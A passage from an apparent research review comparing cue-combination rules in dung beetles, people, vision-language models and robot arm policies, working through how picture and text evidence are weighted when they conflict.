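The simulation's average directions didn't differ significantly from people's at rotations of 15 to 45 degrees, but this is weak support because each group had only five or six people. At 90 degrees, the simulated average direction did differ for nearby towers, and the full distributions of endpoints differed for both near and distant towers. The simulations left out the seven people who ignored the towers, and the reported comparisons stop at 90 degrees, before the switch.

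A neural network that acts over many steps could likewise integrate its cues at every step and still end up where one cue points.

### Dung beetles with two compasses

Some dung beetles use the sun and the wind to roll a ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line. Shaverdian, Dirlik and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted cue integration for straight-line orientation*, tested them indoors with a green light as the sun and fans as the wind. The researchers could make the sun cue less reliable by raising the light, because a sun almost overhead gives little information about direction. After a beetle chose a direction, they shifted the wind by 60 or 120 degrees and recorded how far the beetle turned.

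| Height of the sun (wind at 2.5 m/s) | Average turn after a 60° shift | Average turn after a 120° shift |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | −9° | 16° |
| 60° | 55° | no common direction |
| 75° | 78° | 116° |
| 86° | 74° | 123° |

Beetles followed the sun when it was low and the wind when the sun was high. With a slower wind, they followed the sun even when it was at 75 degrees. With the stronger wind, a larger conflict between the cues generally made the beetles' turns more scattered. That wouldn't happen if they followed the more reliable cue and ignored the other, although their switching between cues looks like that rule.

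At a height of 60 degrees, where the two cues were about equally reliable, the beetles seemed lost after a 120-degree shift. But when 11 of them each left the arena ten times under this conflict, every beetle's exits clustered around its own new direction, a pattern that averaging across beetles would have hidden.

Shaverdian and colleagues explain the results with a vector sum. Each cue is an arrow that points in the direction the cue indicates and is as long as the cue's weight, and the beetle goes in the direction of the two arrows laid end to end. Suppose that one arrow is twice as long as the other:

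| Angle between the cues | Turn away from the stronger cue, vector sum | Turn predicted by an ordinary weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 10° | 10° |
| 60° | 19° | 20° |
| 120° | 30° | 40° |
| 170° | 10° | 57° |

At small angles, the vector sum is nearly identical to a weighted average. When the cues point in nearly opposite directions, the shorter arrow mainly cancels part of the longer one, so the result points almost where the stronger cue does. The weights are the same in every row, and the calculation involves no judgment about whether the cues belong together.

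The researchers compared five models on the beetles' turns. A vector sum with reliability-based weights did about as well as a strict rule of following the stronger cue. It did much better when they exaggerated the difference between the weights, and best when they also gave each beetle a slight preference for sun or wind. These changes added one or two fitted parameters, but the ranking stayed the same after the researchers corrected for them. The ordinary weighted average came last by a wide margin, partly because it doesn't work for angles. For example, it averages 0 and 360 degrees, which are the same direction, to 180.

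### Varying the conflict in a network test

Causal inference with averaging and the beetles' vector sum are both single rules that look like blending at one conflict size and like the dominance of one cue at another. So a test at a single size can't distinguish a network that follows such a rule from one that has a separate rule for large conflicts. The test needs a range of sizes, from well below the noise in the cues to several times that noise. With fixed weights, the less influential cue's effect on the answer keeps growing in proportion to the conflict, whereas under causal inference it grows, levels off and then shrinks.

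The idea that widely separated cues have different causes doesn't explain why the mouse is less likely to go for cheese that is far from the corner. The distance between a flash and a sound is evidence about their sources because, if there were one source, both measurements would agree apart from noise. The distance between the cheese and the corner isn't a measurement error, so a network that values both places has nothing to infer from it.

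The model might apply if the mouse treats the cheese and the corner as two signs of where a single reward is, but even then it wouldn't predict which way the mouse goes. People who infer separate sources know which position to report because the experimenter has asked about the sound. The mouse has no such instruction, so if it stopped combining the cues, it could go to either the cheese or the corner.

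Image labels don't suit the test either, because they have no scale for measuring how far the cues disagree. Making one cue fainter weakens its evidence but doesn't change the size of the conflict.

A proper test needs a network that estimates a quantity, such as an object's position, a robot's heading or the number of events in a recording, from two noisy measurements. Its training must also include some cases where the measurements come from different sources. If they always come from the same source, training won't teach the network when to stop combining them, and its response to a large conflict would show only how it extrapolates.

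Such a test could be more direct than the human experiments because a network's measurements are its input, which the experimenter can set exactly. A person's internal measurements are hidden, so researchers infer the strategy from the spread of responses. Moving one of the network's measurements away from the other in small steps, with everything else fixed, would produce a smooth curve in its responses if it averages and a jump if it selects. A very steep curve would still be hard to tell from a jump, as with the mouse.

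A network with a deterministic output can't match probabilities, but one that outputs a probability for every possible position can resemble all three strategies, depending on how the program turns those probabilities into a single answer. Suppose it gives a 35 percent probability to positions near the flash and 65 percent to positions near the sound. Reporting the mean of this distribution amounts to averaging, reporting the center of the larger peak amounts to selection, and drawing a position at random from it comes close to probability matching. The researcher should therefore examine the whole distribution before attributing any of these strategies to the network.

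## Which rule predicts how vision-language models resolve conflicts?

Unlike the maze policy, a vision-language model can be tested with only the picture or only the text. Each rule for combining cues uses those two measurements to predict what the model will do when the picture and the text disagree.

Barua and colleagues ran this test on 2,765 questions, each with a picture that supports one answer and a short passage that supports another. In one example, the picture shows a skier on Fischer skis and the passage says they are Rossignols. A thousand of the questions are about scanned documents, a thousand about everyday photographs and 765 about real-world scenes such as streets with traffic lights.

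The researchers degraded each source at six levels, blurring the picture by up to 32 pixels and replacing up to 100% of the passage's words with random ones, giving 36 combinations. They tested four small models with public parameters: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. For each input, they measured the log-odds of the passage's answer against the picture's answer given the question alone (the prior), then with the passage, the picture or both added.

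### Predicting combinations left out of the fitting

The researchers fitted the cue weights on the 11 combinations in which at most one source was degraded. They then tested the rules on the other 25, using questions not used in the fitting. This resembles the stricter test proposed earlier for the maze.

They compared several rules. One follows the more confident source, predicting that the log-odds with both sources equal whichever single-source value is farther from zero. Another adds the unweighted evidence from both sources to the prior. The weighted sum first multiplies each source's evidence by a fitted weight, and another version of it adds an interaction term, the product of the two evidence strengths. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the log-odds that each rule predicts.

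| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3.5 | Gemma3 | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More confident source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Unweighted sum | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Weighted sum | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Weighted sum with interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The weighted sum beats the rule of following the more confident source by 0.22 to 0.35, and adding the interaction term improves the sum by at most 0.001. Larger versions of three of the models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, gave similar results.

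Some changes in behavior were abrupt. On the scanned documents, a blur of just 2 pixels was enough to move Qwen3.5 from the picture's answer to the text's. The weighted sum predicts this without a switch between sources. Mild blur makes small print illegible, so the evidence from the picture alone also drops sharply. On photographs, where fine detail matters less, the shift was gradual.

If cue weights belong to the model and not to one kind of damage, they should still predict its preferences when the experimenter degrades the sources in another way. Barua and colleagues blacked out pixels instead of blurring them, and had a language model rewrite each passage into fluent but less and less informative versions. The Rossignol passage, for example, ended up mentioning only French winter sports gear. The old weights predicted the models' preferences almost as well as weights fitted to the new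 damage, with R² lower by at most 0.021.

### Following the text while weighting the picture more

Qwen3.5 gives the picture a larger weight than the text on all three kinds of question, yet it follows the text on the real-world scenes. These are its average values for undamaged inputs:

| Questions | Text evidence | Text weight | Picture evidence | Picture weight | Prior | Predicted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
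| Documents | 4.36 | 0.542 | −3.03 | 0.820 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Photographs | 6.13 | 0.426 | −3.01 | 0.756 | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| Real-world scenes | 4.77 | 0.477 | −1.65 | 0.707 | −0.10 | 1.00 |

On the real-world scenes, the text contributes 4.77 × 0.477, or about 2.3, and the picture contributes −1.65 × 0.707, or about −1.2. Adding the small prior gives log-odds of 1.0, or a probability of 0.73 for the text's answer. For documents, the weights are similar, but the picture's evidence is nearly twice as strong, and the two sources almost cancel.

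The text's evidence was stronger than the picture's for every model on every kind of question, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.8. This is unsurprising, because the passage states its answer, while the model has to infer the picture's answer. When the models had only an undamaged picture, they preferred its intended answer 69 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 92 to 96 percent for passages. Some questions were therefore not real conflicts for a given model, because it would have chosen the text's answer from the picture alone.

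Earlier studies described vision-language models as having a "blind faith in text". Stronger evidence from the text can explain much of this preference, but not always all of it. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, gave the text more weight than the picture, by a factor of 1.06 on documents and about 1.45 on the other questions.

Barua and colleagues measured the prior, the remaining term in the sum, but did not vary it. An experiment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* did. The researchers recolored objects in photographs, producing purple bananas and green stop signs, and asked six models either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?". Naming the object lowered the probability of the displayed color by 0.04 to 0.09. As the researchers drained the color from the photographs, the drop stayed about the same size in absolute terms,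 but in five of the six models it grew as a share of the answer, from 6–12 percent to 10–36 percent.

An additive rule predicts roughly this. Suppose the word "banana" subtracts 0.4 from the log-odds of "purple". If the probability was 0.70 without the word, it falls to 0.61, a loss of 13 percent. If the color is faint and the probability was only 0.25, it falls to 0.18, a loss of 27 percent, although the word's effect on the log-odds is the same. But the exact sizes of these losses remain untested. The researchers built a prediction from each model's own prior and evidence, but it was off by up to 0.32 even for objects with no usual color, so they did not rely on it.

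### Which switching rules are still possible?

The comparison with the more confident source favors the weighted sum, which has two fitted parameters while the other rule has none. The unweighted sum also has no fitted parameters, and it beats the more confident source by only 0.03 for three of the models and 0.11 for the fourth. In three of the twelve pairings of a model with a set of questions, following the more confident source had a higher R² than the unweighted sum, though the unweighted sum came closer to the observed probabilities in all twelve. Much of the weighted sum's lead may therefore come from having fitted weights. A fairer comparison would use a rule that picks one source and multiplies its log-odds by a fitted factor, but Barua and colleagues did not test one.

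The missing interaction is also weak evidence against this kind of switching, because even a perfectly sharp gate can produce an interaction term close to zero. Suppose a model follows the more confident source. If the text's evidence is 4 and the picture's is −1, its log-odds are 4. If the text's evidence is 1 and the picture's is −4, its log-odds are −4. The product of the two values is −4 both times, so an interaction term would push both predictions in the same direction, when one needs to go up and the other down.

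In a more informative comparison in the appendix, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the log-odds from the text's evidence, the picture's evidence and the prior. A forest can learn thresholds, so it could reproduce any gate that depends on the strength of the evidence. It improved on the weighted sum by at most 0.015 and did worse for two of the four models. The researchers trained and tested on all 36 combinations of damage, so the comparison doesn't show how a forest would perform on unseen ones. Still, if the models used a strong gate of this kind, the forest should have had a clear advantage.

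A gate could depend on features the forest was not given, such as the type of question or how official the passage sounds. The researchers also fitted separate weights for each set of questions, so their rule allows a model to weight its sources differently for documents and photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B may do this to some extent, given how much its ratio of text to picture weight varies. To test for such a gate, a researcher could train a small network to choose the weights from the question and the two sources, then check whether it predicts new conflicts better than fixed weights do. The weighted sum leaves 14 to 31 percent of the variation unexplained, so there is room for improvement, although some of that variation may be measurement noise.

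All of these results concern the log-odds between two answers that the experimenters supplied. A model may put nearly all its probability on a third answer, or on a capitalized version of one of the two. In a check on 90 examples, the median probability that Gemma3 gave to the two supplied answers together, at the point where they first differ, was about 3 in 100 million. Starting its reply with "The answer is" raised the median to 0.6.

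They also let the models reason about some of the conflicts before choosing between the two answers in a multiple-choice format. In cases where swapping the answer letters didn't change the choice, the models picked the answer favored by the log-odds 75 to 82 percent of the time. Agreement was 82 to 94 percent in the third of cases with the largest log-odds and 63 to 69 percent in the third with the smallest. So the weighted sum predicts a model's initial leaning better than its answer after reasoning, especially when the cues are nearly balanced.

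### Do answers that flip between layers show a switch?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, looked for signs of indecision inside the models. They asked six models about the color of a shape and made each source harder separately, by shrinking or partly hiding the shape in the picture, or by replacing "blue" in the text with a clue such as the color of a morpho butterfly's wings. They measured a model's uncertainty about each source alone by its entropy, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one answer and grows as the probability spreads out. Their measure of relative uncertainty is

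relative uncertainty = 2 × (H_text − H_picture) / (H_text + H_picture)

where H is the entropy with one source. The more uncertain the text was relative to the picture, the less often the models followed it, and the decline was smooth in all six. (A smooth average of this kind fits both blending and switching.)

A model's balance point is the point at which it follows the text and the picture equally often. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a measure of the model's inherent preference. A model with a balance point of −1 favors pictures, because it follows the two equally often only when the text's entropy is a third of the picture's, for example 0.3 against 0.9.

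By this measure, Qwen2.5-VL strongly favors pictures. But when Barua and colleagues fitted weights to two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, the weights favored text in the smaller model and were about equal in the larger. The two measures can disagree because a balance point mixes the prior with the cue weights, and because entropy measures how spread out the answers are, not how strongly a source favors one answer over another. The tasks also differed. "Inherent preference" may therefore be less stable than the name suggests.

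A vision-language model processes its input in a series of layers, and researchers can read off the leading answer after each one. When one source was much clearer than the other, the models settled on the clearer source's answer early. Near the balance point, the leading answer switched back and forth between the text's and the picture's. *Beyond Fixed Biases*, a 2026 conference abstract that appears to describe the same research under a new title, reports these oscillations in the middle and late layers.

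An additive process would produce the same oscillations as a model switching between sources. Suppose that three successive layers change the log-odds by −0.3, +0.4 and −0.5. If the log-odds start at 0.2, they become −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, and the leading answer changes three times. If they start at 3.2, the same three changes take them to 2.9, 3.3 and 2.8, and the leading answer never changes. To show that a model switches, a researcher would have to find that the size of the changes in log-odds, and not just which answer leads, depends on how close the conflict is.

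*Beyond Fixed Biases* also reports attempts to change the models' preferences through further training. Training on easy cases, where one source dominates, did not carry over to other cases, but training on cases near the balance point did. This makes sense if models add weighted evidence. With evidence of 6 from the text and −0.5 from the picture, almost any pair of weights gives the text's answer, so the example hardly constrains the weights. With evidence of 2 from the text and −2 from the picture, the answer depends only on the weights.

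### When the answer is a number

The rules are easier to tell apart when a model has to estimate a quantity, because it can then give an answer between the two cues. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested nine models on three such tasks: locating a marker on a line, comparing the lengths of two lines, and judging the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. The models received each problem as a picture, as text (such as a line typed out in characters) or as both. The picture and text agreed, so the experiment measured how well the models combine cues, not which cue they follow when the two conflict.

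When the researchers blurred the pictures of the two lines, many of the models relied on them less, as reliability weighting predicts. GPT-5 Mini did badly on the path task, where the picture influenced its answers even though the text was far more reliable. Its error was 1 percent of the error made by always guessing the middle of the range when it had only the text, and 20 percent when it had only the picture. Reliability is the inverse of the squared error, so the text was about 400 times as reliable and the picture should have had a weight of about 0.0025. Even a weight of 0.1 would raise the error from 1 to about 2.2 percent if the two errors were independent.

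GPT-5 Mini was thus inefficient because it used a weak cue too much, not because it was generally insensitive to uncertainty. Ma and colleagues also scored whether the models relied more on their expectations when the evidence got worse or the expectations were better founded. GPT-5 Mini's scores on the three tasks add up to 11.9 out of 15, the highest of the nine models.

Llama-4 Maverick combined cues in a way that a weighted average can't explain. Its answers with both sources were more accurate than the best weighted average of its answers from each source alone, and a random forest fitted them better than the linear rules did. The model might make a separate estimate from each source and use the one from the better source on each problem, or it might use the picture to help it read the text and make only one estimate.

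The marker experiment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* created conflicts between a picture and a sentence. The researchers gave six models a picture of a marker on a ruled line and a sentence stating an interval, such as "between 0.4 and 0.6". The interval's midpoint differed from the marker's position by 0.05 or 0.10. The researchers varied the blur of the marker and the width of the interval, then compared the weight each model gave the picture with the weight an ideal observer would give it.

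In all six models, the picture's weight rose with the ideal weight, but by less. For a 0.10 increase in the ideal weight, the weight rose by about 0.08 in Qwen3-VL-32B and about 0.01 in Phi-4-multimodal, which have the highest and lowest slopes (0.82 and 0.11). The slopes depend on how the ideal observer is defined. If the interval in the sentence is treated as a bell curve, two of the models have slopes of 0.99, which is almost ideal. Their slopes fall to 0.69 and 0.82 if every value inside the interval is equally likely and the rest are ruled out, which is closer to what the sentence says.

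As noted earlier, many of the answers simply copied the middle of the interval. This seems to contradict the results of Barua and colleagues, but an additive rule can also produce copying. Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, and the product of two distributions doesn't always peak between them. Suppose that the text favors 0.50, the picture favors 0.60, and 0.55 is the compromise:

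| Probabilities | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: text alone | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Broad: picture alone | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Broad: combined | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Sharp: text alone | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sharp: picture alone | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Sharp: combined | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

When the distributions are broad, the most probable answer is the compromise, but when they are sharp, the compromise almost disappears and a slight advantage for either source decides the answer. The models in the marker experiment always gave their most probable answer, so with sharp distributions they would have copied the text on some inputs and read the picture on others, without a gate. A model that writes numbers token by token may well have sharp distributions when a sentence has just mentioned the limits of an interval. The researchers recorded only the answers, so the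 data don't show whether this happened. The copying does rule out that these models usually average two estimates, as people do when judging the height of a bar.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

The most extreme results come from robot policies that control a simulated arm using camera images and a written instruction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* tested two of them, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on sets of tabletop tasks that differ in how much information the instruction adds to the images. In one set, the same scene allows ten different goals, so only the instruction identifies the task. In another, each target object always appears with the same companion objects, so the scene reveals the task and the instruction is redundant.

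The researchers left the scene unchanged and gave the policy the instruction for a different task that was possible there. In other runs, they replaced the instruction with gibberish or left it blank.

| Policy and scenes | Did the instructed task | Did the scene's usual task | Success with an unreadable instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, only the instruction identifies the task | 97% | – | 10–13% |
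| OpenVLA-OFT, the layout also identifies it | 0–1% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| π0.5, only the instruction identifies the task | 97% | – | 7–12% |
| π0.5, the layout also identifies it | 28% | 30% | 62–72% |

OpenVLA-OFT follows instructions almost perfectly in one kind of scene and not at all in the other. A single copy trained on both kinds showed the same difference (98 and 0 percent), so it doesn't come from comparing separately trained networks.

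Training can produce this pattern because it changes a network only to the extent that the network is still making errors. A simplified policy might choose between two tasks by adding the evidence from the layout and the instruction. At the start, the log-odds of the correct task are zero and its probability is 0.5, so the error is 0.5. If the network learns the layout first, perhaps because it already recognizes objects well, and this raises the log-odds to 5, the probability rises to 0.993 and the error falls to 0.007. The pressure to learn the instruction is then about 75 times weaker than at the start, and it keeps shrinking as the layout's contribution grows. If the same layout goes with every task, learning the layout can't reduce the error, so the network has to learn the instruction.

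A policy without a gate can still behave differently in the two kinds of scene. If the instruction always adds 4 to the log-odds of the instructed task, and the layout contributes nothing in one scene and −10 in the other, the policy follows the instruction 98 percent of the time in the first scene and 0.2 percent in the second. For the same reason, a score of 0 percent doesn't prove that the instruction has no influence. Its influence could be far too small to overcome the layout, and would then be detectable only in the policy's internal preferences.

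Redundancy doesn't always have so large an effect. π0.5 still responded to redundant instructions, and in 42 percent of the conflicts it completed neither task. Unlike the mouse at a decision square, an arm can move to a point between two objects, so some of these failures might be compromises. But the researchers report only which task the arm completed. In a third set of tasks, the instruction is redundant because all ten tasks have the same goal, yet OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to 61–64 percent when the instruction was unreadable. Three sets of tasks are also too few to show that redundancy, rather than some other difference between the scenes, is responsible.

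The researchers therefore tried to create the effect themselves. They took the scene with ten goals, where policies obey the instruction, and painted a colored square in the corner of every training image. Each task had its own color, so the square alone identified the task. If redundancy were enough to make a network ignore the instruction, the policy trained on these images should have obeyed it less.

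When the instruction conflicted with the square, the policy trained with the square followed the instruction 92 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for a policy trained without it. When the instruction was unreadable, the first policy did the task indicated by the square only 7 to 8 percent of the time, against 3 to 6 percent for the other. It had apparently never learned to use the square. The researchers think this is because the base model could already connect instructions to tasks, so using the square would have reduced its error very little. If so, a network trained on two redundant cues is likely to neglect one of them, and which one depends on which is easier for it to use at the start. The fine-tuning was fairly short, at about 15,000 steps, and adjusted only a limited part of the network. A network trained from scratch, without any existing ability to read instructions,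 might have learned to use the square and ignored the words.
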